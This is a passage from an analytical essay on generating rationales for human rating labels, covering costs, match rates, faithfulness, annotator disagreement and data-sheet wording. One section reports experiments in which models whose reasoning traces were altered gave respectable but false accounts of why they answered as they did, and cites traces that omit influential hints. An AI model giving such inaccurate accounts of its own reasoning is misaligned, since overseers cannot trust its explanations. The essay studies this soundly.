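| 0.30 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
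| 0.05 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 100 |

For post hoc rationales, suppose that the developer generates $m$ candidates per item and that generating, stripping and checking one candidate cost $g$, $s$ and $v$. If a share $a$ of the items ends up with an accepted rationale, the cost per accepted rationale is

$$C = \frac{m\,(g+s+v)}{a}$$

With three candidates and one call per step, post hoc generation takes 9 calls per item, compared with 16 for full forward sampling. At one call per step, it takes more calls than forward sampling only with six or more candidates. Zhang and colleagues' remark may still be correct for their set-up, whose call counts are unknown.

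### Match rates and thinking in practice

The cost of forward sampling depends heavily on the match rate, and Rao and Callison-Burch report recent values for three judges that rated each text once per criterion. On chatbot responses from HelpSteer2, GPT-5.6 Luna exactly matched the human ratings 39.2% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 54.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8%. On essays by English learners, which people also rated on five levels, the rates were 14.1%, 29.8% and 15.0%, in the same order.

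High match rates do not always mean good judgment. A baseline that gave every HelpSteer2 response the same rating matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any of the three judges. Forward sampling on such data takes little compute partly because many labels are the same.

The models also used very different amounts of reasoning. Over 3,778 ratings on graded scales, GPT-5.6 Luna used an average of 89 reasoning tokens, Gemini 677 and DeepSeek 806. Developers pay for these tokens even when the reasoning is hidden.

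### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a developer has 1,000 student essays of about 400 words each. Each request includes an essay and the codebook, about 1,000 input tokens in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the open-weight generator, and Claude Opus 5.5 is the proprietary one. DeepSeek V4 Pro also removes the leaks, with thinking off, and verifies Claude's rationales.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens, and half as much in batches. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro at 1.32 and 3.96 dollars at peak times and half as much at other times. Training data isn't needed immediately, so the example uses the batch price for Claude and the off-peak price for DeepSeek. At full prices, all the costs would double, but the relative costs would not change.

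| Call | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward attempt | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,000 | 800 | 0.22 |
| One post hoc explanation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Removing leaks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 600 | 150 | 0.07 |
| One verifier vote | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,150 | 800 | 0.23 |

The token counts in this example are assumptions. The 800 output tokens for a forward attempt are close to what Rao and Callison-Burch measured for DeepSeek's smaller model. Claude's assumed output is 600 hidden thinking tokens plus 200 tokens for the explanation and its list of details.

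Sixteen forward attempts per essay cost about 36 dollars for the whole dataset. If the developer stops at each essay's first match, the cost falls to about 14 dollars at a match rate of 15% and about 5 dollars at 46.8%, assuming every essay has the same match rate.

In practice, the match rate varies between items, so forward sampling costs more than it would if every item had the average rate. An earlier example had 600 items with a match rate of 30%, 300 with 5% and 100 with 1%. If every item had the average rate of 19.6%, sampling would take 4.9 calls per item. It actually takes an average of 6.8, because items with low match rates use up most of their sixteen attempts. The total cost is about 15 dollars for 781 traces.

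Three post hoc candidates per essay from Claude, with one verifier vote each, cost about 39 dollars for the 1,000 essays, including 18 dollars for thinking that the developer can't read. If the verifier accepts a rationale for 810 of the essays, as in the same example, each accepted rationale costs 4.8 cents, compared with about 2 cents for a native trace.

Caching hardly changes the result. Both companies charge much less for input they have recently processed, and the developer sends the same codebook and essay repeatedly. But input accounts for only $6 of the $30 that Claude's explanations cost, so even if input were free, the explanations would still cost $24.

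### Where the order reverses

The costs are equal at the match rate

$$p^* = \frac{f\,a}{m\,(g+s+v)}$$

where $f$ is the cost of one forward attempt. Below this rate, an accepted post hoc rationale is cheaper than a native trace. The next table gives the result for several post hoc generators. Forward sampling always uses DeepSeek V4 Pro and stops at the first match, and the token counts and the accepted share of 81% stay the same.

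GPT-6 Sol's prices come from OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra's come from the model page *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.2's standard prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the batch discount halves them.

| Post hoc generator | Input / output price in dollars per million tokens | Dollars per 1,000 items | Cents per accepted rationale | Match rate at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
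| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.66 / 1.98 | 16 | 2.0 | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 / 5 | 24 | 3.0 | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 / 10 | 39 | 4.8 | 4.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 / 20 | 69 | 8.5 | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 / 25 | 84 | 10.4 | 2.2% |

In the first row, the developer would want a verifier from another model family, so the cost assumes one at the same price.

All the match rates that Rao and Callison-Burch measured are above 11.5%, so on data like theirs, forward sampling with an open-weight model would be cheaper for a typical item than post hoc rationales from any generator in the table, including the open-weight model itself.

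The cost ranking depends on whether the developer stops sampling at the first match. If the developer draws all sixteen attempts, as Zhang and colleagues did, forward sampling costs $36 at any match rate. Post hoc rationales from Claude Opus 5.5 are then cheaper per usable text when the match rate is below 8.2%, and those from DeepSeek V4 Pro are always cheaper. Drawing all sixteen attempts and keeping only the first match wastes money unless the developer needs the other attempts, for example to measure the match rate.

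Thinking length matters almost as much as price. If Claude Opus 5.5 thought for only 90 tokens before each explanation, the costs would be equal at a match rate of 7.6%. With 2,000 tokens, they would be equal at 2.2%. A developer should therefore run about twenty items and check the billed token counts before estimating the cost of a full dataset. On models with an effort setting, a lower setting may be enough for a short explanation.

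GPT-4o's visible reasoning costs about as much per attempt as DeepSeek's traces, because GPT-4o's higher price per token roughly cancels out the savings from having no hidden thinking. At batch rates of $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 250 tokens of visible reasoning costs 0.25 cents.

### The price of a careful check

One verifier vote per candidate is cheap but is a weak check. The stricter procedure uses five votes on each rationale and five more on the essay alone, which raises the cost with Claude Opus 5.5 from $39 to $78. The votes account for $46 of that, more than the explanations. At $78, post hoc rationales cost the same as native traces when the match rate is only 2.3%.

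The decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch compared with LLM judges may be cheaper verifiers. A decision model reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without generating text. The label-recovery check needs these probabilities, with and without the rationale. Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, costs $0.02 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Checking 1,000 essays, each once alone and once with each of three candidate rationales, would cost about 9 cents.

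Rao and Callison-Burch did not test decision models on rationales, so a developer would first have to run the wrong-rating control. On ordinary rating tasks, the Decider was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in only 5 of 27 comparisons and more accurate in 8. But it tends to make the same mistakes as LLMs, which makes it less useful for verification. When the Decider was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% if their errors were independent. For another decision model, Jev, the figure was 96.0%.

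These shared errors also affect forward sampling. If an open-weight model rarely matches the human rating on some items, another model will often fail on the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even the vendors' more expensive models repeated the errors. Paying for a stronger forward generator may therefore recover few of the hard items, whereas showing the generator the label produces an explanation for each one immediately. Some of these items will have wrong labels, however, and explanations of those labels have no value.

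### Combining the methods

A developer can save money by using forward sampling first and generating post hoc rationales only for the items it fails on. In the example with three groups of items, sixteen attempts leave 219 items without a trace. Running three candidates from Claude Opus 5.5 on each of these costs about 9 dollars and produces about 120 accepted rationales, since the verifier rejects more rationales for hard items. The two steps together produce 901 texts for 24 dollars, compared with 810 texts for 39 dollars from post hoc rationales alone.

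The saving depends on how hard the remaining items are. At a match rate of 5%, a native trace costs 4.5 cents and a post hoc rationale costs 5.6 cents if the verifier accepts rationales for 70% of such items. At a match rate of 1% and an acceptance rate of 30%, a native trace costs 22 cents and a post hoc rationale costs 13 cents. Most of the benefit comes from covering more items. Mixing native traces with post hoc rationales, which differ in style, remains a problem for fine-tuning but hardly matters when an LLM only extracts critiques for a rubric.

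Cost should rarely decide whether to use native traces or post hoc rationales for codebook refinement. Zhang and colleagues' standard setting uses at most 300 texts on a five-point scale. For 300 texts, native traces cost about $6, rationales from Claude Opus 5.5 about $14, and rationales from GPT-6 Astra about $31, although rare ratings may require a larger pool of texts. The time needed to read 50 rationales carefully probably costs more than any of these amounts.

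Fine-tuning needs thousands of texts, so differences in cost per text add up. For the 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2, generating three post hoc candidates per response with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about 835 dollars. Forward sampling with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about 770 dollars with sixteen attempts per response, or about 100 dollars if the developer stopped at the first match and every item had a match rate of 46.8%. Forward sampling, the cheaper method, also has better evidence behind it.

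Post hoc rationales are therefore most useful where an open-weight model does badly or the developer needs only a few hundred texts:

| Case | Text to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches people reasonably often at every rating level | Native traces, stopping at the first match | Highest average tau and lowest cost |
| The open-weight model does well overall but never matches some items | Native traces, with post hoc rationales for the remaining items | Better coverage for a small extra cost |
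| A proprietary model explains the ratings clearly better, and the goal is a new codebook | Post hoc rationales | A few hundred are enough, and the cost is small |
| A model without hidden thinking matches people about as often as a reasoning model does | Visible reasoning, sampled without the label | No stripping or label-recovery check |
| The goal is to fine-tune a rater, and native traces are unavailable | Visible reasoning, sampled without the label | About half of the native gain in tau, while no comparable result exists for post hoc rationales |
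| Every model rarely matches the human ratings | Post hoc rationales, after a person has reviewed a sample of the labels | More sampling is expensive, and the labels may be wrong |

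## What a rationale can and cannot show about the rater's reasons

Suppose someone finds the stripped lighthouse rationale in a dataset, next to the annotator's 2. They could read three different claims into it:

- The annotator gave a 2 because the letter alone could not hold their interest.
- The generator arrived at this explanation by weighing the letter against the tins and the quarrel.
- The weak scenes after the letter are a good reason to give the story a 2.

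The label-recovery check tests only whether the reasons support the rating. The generator and the verifier have no information about the annotator except the rating, so a rationale that gives the annotator's real reason has no advantage over one that gives a different but equally good reason. The check also can't show how the generator produced the rationale, because the verifier receives only the finished text. The rating was in the generator's prompt, so the generator didn't have to work it out. A pass is also weak evidence that the reasons support the rating unless rationales for false ratings usually fail.

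Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground-truth human reasoning to compare the traces with, and they leave the traces' validity outside the scope of their paper. Yet in their conclusion they call the traces "high-fidelity proxies for the reasoning paths of human judges". Their experiments support the narrower claim that the traces help LLM raters agree with people.

### Guessing what a person thought

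A study of chatbot users suggests that people's reasons are hard to guess. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people use one of 20 language models for tasks of their own choosing. The participants wrote 10,174 private notes on why they sent their messages and how they reacted to the responses. One participant asked a general question about preparing for a trip. They privately wrote that they were anxious about travelling abroad with little experience, and that they found the model's checklist generic because it ignored the conference they were going to.

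GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer such notes from the conversations. An LLM judge scored the similarity from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The averages were 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the models could also read the user's next message, if there was one, when inferring reactions. Jin and colleagues explain that several thoughts usually fit the same conversation, and that the right one often depends on something the model can't observe.

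A rationale generator has a similar problem, and a single digit gives it less information than a user's next message would. But annotators follow a codebook, which narrows the possible reasons. The notes are also an imperfect standard, because they cover only thoughts that people were aware of, and writing them down may have changed what people thought.

An annotator's other work can provide some of the missing information. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who each labeled how the same pairs of sentences relate and explained every label. The researchers trained classifiers to identify which of the four had produced a given label and explanation. The best classifier was right 56.5% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing.

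Part of this signal is writing style, such as length or frequent use of words like "might", so recognising an author is easier than recovering how they reason. Imitating the annotators was also harder than recognising them. Putting 50 of a person's examples in the prompt gave limited and unstable results, but fine-tuning a model on that person's annotations worked better. Label-only data contains no explanations to learn from, and a median rating doesn't even record who gave which score.

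### Explanations that follow a label

Showing a model a label can affect both its judgment and its explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the same LLM had written both summaries. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

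Without labels, the judges chose summary 1 in 51% of pairs on average. When the researchers labelled summary 1 as written by an LLM and summary 2 as produced by an older method, the figure rose to 92%. With the labels swapped, it was still 86%, although a judge that chose by label should have switched to summary 2. The paper describes this result as strong anchoring in one place and negligible anchoring in another. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it is less clear that the judges based their choices on the content of the labels.

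Tapwal and colleagues also looked at pairs for which the verdict stayed the same after labels appeared. In these cases, Mistral's explanations matched the label's wording about 43% of the time, Llama's 25% to 35%, and those of the other three judges 10% or less. The researchers also report that the explanations changed greatly, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to accept, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula.

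The evidence that explanations shift to fit a given label comes mainly from two small models, and the labels identified the source of a summary, not a human rating. It is still a good reason to keep irrelevant facts out of the generation prompt. If the prompt includes a student's name or school, the generator may use it in the rationale.

Tapwal and colleagues had more success with Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and may not change them when it scores the summaries. In one test, the judges gave a verdict with swapped labels and then saw the correct ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% with locked notes. Locked notes also led the judges to call most pairs a tie, which suits near-identical summaries but would be less useful where the texts really differ.

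The same idea could make post hoc rationales more trustworthy. The generator would write notes on the story before seeing the rating, then build its explanation from those notes alone. It could no longer call the prose flat just because the rating was low. However, it could not explain a rating that depends on something it overlooked, so the method would lose some of the hard items. The method would need to be tested on ratings before anyone relied on it.

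### Asking a model why it gave an answer

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by having a model rate the story first and then asking for its reasons. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well models explain their own answers. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

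The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace as if the model had written it. An extreme hint was to leave out Einstein because the model hated humans, and a milder, plausible one was to leave him out because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

| Result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
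|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Explanations that disclosed the extreme hint | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Explanations that disclosed the plausible hint | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasoning changed most of the lists, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned the extreme reason. They gave respectable reasons instead, such as a diversity of fields.

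The disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing from the list, but in another that they asked it after all 30,000 responses with a hint. If they always asked, some questions were about items that were on the list. DeepSeek-R1's true rate for plausible hints could then be as high as 63%, but its rate for extreme hints would still be only about 7%.

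If a model can give a false account of a cause as obvious as hateful sentences inserted into its trace, its answer to "why did you give this story a 2?" is weak evidence of what produced the 2. This evidence comes from making lists rather than rating, though, and nobody inserts hateful sentences into an ordinary rater's trace.

### Native traces are no gold standard

The same experiment shows that a native trace can change the answer, which is one real advantage over a post hoc rationale. But the trace can still be an incomplete record of what influenced the answer. Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning, and corrected their own errors without saying so. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers.

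Even a complete trace would describe only the model's reasons. When DeepSeek-R1 and an annotator both give the lighthouse story a 2, the model may have objected to the tins and the annotator to the quarrel. Replacing a post hoc rationale with a native trace therefore doesn't help us learn what the annotator thought. For training a rater or refining a codebook, it makes more sense to compare rationales and traces by how well the resulting ratings agree with people's.

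If a fine-tuned rater writes its rationale before its rating, a developer can test whether the rationale affects the rating by editing it. For example, in a rationale for the lighthouse story, the developer could replace "we learn nothing from the tins" with "the tins build suspense" and let the rater continue from there. If the rating rarely changes after such edits, the written reasons have little effect on it. A rating that does change shows that they have some influence, but reasons the rater never writes down may also affect it.

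### When annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, there is no single set of reasons to recover. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and careful readers often differ.

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLM explanations could replace human ones for predicting such disagreement. The dataset had 341 sentence pairs, with labels and explanations from four annotators and labels from 100 crowd workers. An LLM read the four labels with either the annotators' explanations or explanations it had written for the same labels, then predicted how the 100 workers had split. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual splits, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

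| What the model read besides the sentences | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Four human labels with human explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| The same labels with model explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| One model explanation for each possible label | 0.295 | 0.252 |

Explanations by the models worked about as well as human ones. Predictions got clearly worse when the researchers substituted explanations of the same label from other sentence pairs, so the content of the explanations mattered. Yet the model explanations differed moderately from the human ones in wording and meaning, so they were good substitutes for this purpose without giving the same reasons.

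The last row matters when generating one rationale for each level of a rating scale. A model can argue for every level, so fluent rationales for all five levels of a scale do not show that readers' ratings cover all five. The real ratings have to determine how much weight each rationale gets.

A later paper, *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), raises three objections to writing explanations backwards from labels. The method needs some human labels to choose among the explanations, it can produce invented reasons for implausible labels, and it explains each label without comparing it with the others. The paper proposes having a reasoning model consider all the options first, then extracting the model's statements for and against each one.

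One of their questions is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and passing. In a single trace, DeepSeek-R1 gave reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" before choosing "accomplished".

The researchers gave the extracted statements to smaller LLMs, which ranked the answers by plausibility. Supporting statements from DeepSeek-R1 raised one LLM's agreement with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) from 0.50 to 0.61 on sentence pairs, from 0.55 to 0.65 on social questions and from 0.54 to 0.61 on commonsense questions. The extracted statements also beat explanations written to justify each given label on nearly all measures. But the annotators' own explanations did even better on the sentence pairs, with a tau of 0.74.

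Statements against an answer were less useful than statements for it, and using them alone made the rankings worse. Chen and colleagues found that the models were often vague when they rejected an option. When a rationale explains why a story deserves a 2 and not a 3, its reasons against the 3 may therefore need closer reading than its reasons for the 2.

Forward reasoning has limits here as well. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed reasoning text between seven open-weight models and compared the resulting answers with those of 100 annotators per item. On one set of sentence pairs, the choice of text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how closely the predictions matched the spread of human answers. Most of the remaining variation in that match depended on which model read the text. A balanced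 trace can suggest why people might disagree, but the individual ratings are a much better guide to how much they disagree.

### How a rationale can justify a biased label

Suppose graders mark down essays written in a regional dialect, even when the argument is just as good and the codebook does not call for it. The generator receives one of these essays with its rating of 2 and looks for faults that could explain the rating. Most student essays have some, such as a thin second paragraph or a repeated word. The verifier accepts these faults as consistent with a 2, and the rationale enters the dataset with no mention of dialect.

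A rating looks better supported with a rationale than as a bare number. If "limited vocabulary" keeps appearing in rationales for dialect essays, codebook refinement could make any bias against dialect worse, because the new rubric may list limited vocabulary as a sign of a weak essay, and every rater that uses the rubric will apply it.

A rater may mark down essays in nonstandard English while its rationales cite other faults. Reading the rationales is unlikely to expose this, because each fault may be real. Checking whether the same fault lowers other students' scores as much is more informative. For example, a rater might give one of these essays a 2 and cite a thin second paragraph. If essays in standard English with an equally thin second paragraph usually get a 3, the paragraph does not explain the 2.

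A developer can also change the dialect and keep everything else fixed, much as Tapwal and colleagues changed labels and kept the summaries. For example, an editor could rewrite 100 essays in standard English without changing the argument, and the rater could score both versions. A consistent difference in scores would show that the rater responds to dialect. Testing the human ratings this way would require new graders who each see only one version of an essay.

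### What to write in a data sheet or audit

A data sheet describes how a dataset came about and what it is suitable for. If it includes post hoc rationales, the column should have a name like "generated explanation", since "annotator rationale" would mislead people who never read the documentation. A short description could read as follows, with invented figures:

A language model wrote these explanations after reading the text, the codebook and the median human rating. No annotator wrote or approved them. In a test on 100 items, a second model recovered the human rating from 90% of the explanations. It also recovered the false rating from 30% of the explanations written for deliberately false ratings.

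The data sheet should also name both models, include the prompts and report how many items have no accepted rationale. The dataset should keep the individual ratings where they exist.

An audit needs similar care with wording:

| Tempting claim | Claim that the evidence can support |
|---|---|
| The annotator gave a 2 because the story drops the letter. | Dropping the letter is a reason to give the story a 2. |
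| This is how the rater reached its rating. | The rater wrote this before its rating, and editing it changed the rating in 60 of 100 tests. |
| Readers disagreed about the humour. | Readers gave a 1, a 2 and a 3, and humour is one possible reason. |
| The explanations show no sign of bias. | Essays got the same average rating in dialect and in standard English. |

The difference between a post hoc rationale and the rater's actual reasons matters most when somebody challenges a rating. A student who asks why an essay got a 2 can reasonably expect to hear what the grader objected to. A post hoc rationale can help a teacher review the essay, but it would be false to present it as the grader's reasons for the score.

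### Letting annotators choose

The only way to learn an annotator's reasons is to ask the annotator. For new datasets, Zhang and colleagues propose having annotators pick from several drafted explanations. This would take little effort, but they have not tested it.

Asking annotators to choose between explanations would add evidence about their reasons that the procedure otherwise lacks. For example, if an annotator rates the lighthouse story 2 and picks the explanation about Ada over the one about the tins, that choice is evidence of why they gave the rating. Choices on 50 stories might also show what the annotator usually cares about, which a single explanation can't.

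The annotators' choice could still mislead, because the real reason may not be among the options, and a fluent explanation may persuade them that they had thought of it themselves. In a related test in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, one annotator marked which model explanations were faithful to the sentences and supported a reasonable label. The rejected explanations were at least as useful as the accepted ones for predicting the crowd's answers, perhaps because they were more varied. Discarding every explanation that nobody picks could therefore remove views that other readers hold.

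Reading time is another problem. At 240 words a minute, three 100-word explanations take 75 seconds to read, nearly as long as Chhun and colleagues expected some workers to need for all six ratings of a story. Shortening each explanation to a single sentence of about 25 words would cut this to roughly 20 seconds per rating. The form should also offer a "none of these" option with space for a few words.

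A small trial could test whether the explanations annotators choose reflect their own reasons. For each of 100 stories, annotators write down their main reason in a few words before they see three possible explanations and pick one. Someone who doesn't know which one they picked then matches each note to the closest explanation. The two choices would agree on about 33 stories by chance. If they don't agree on many more than that, the annotators are probably picking the explanation that sounds best.
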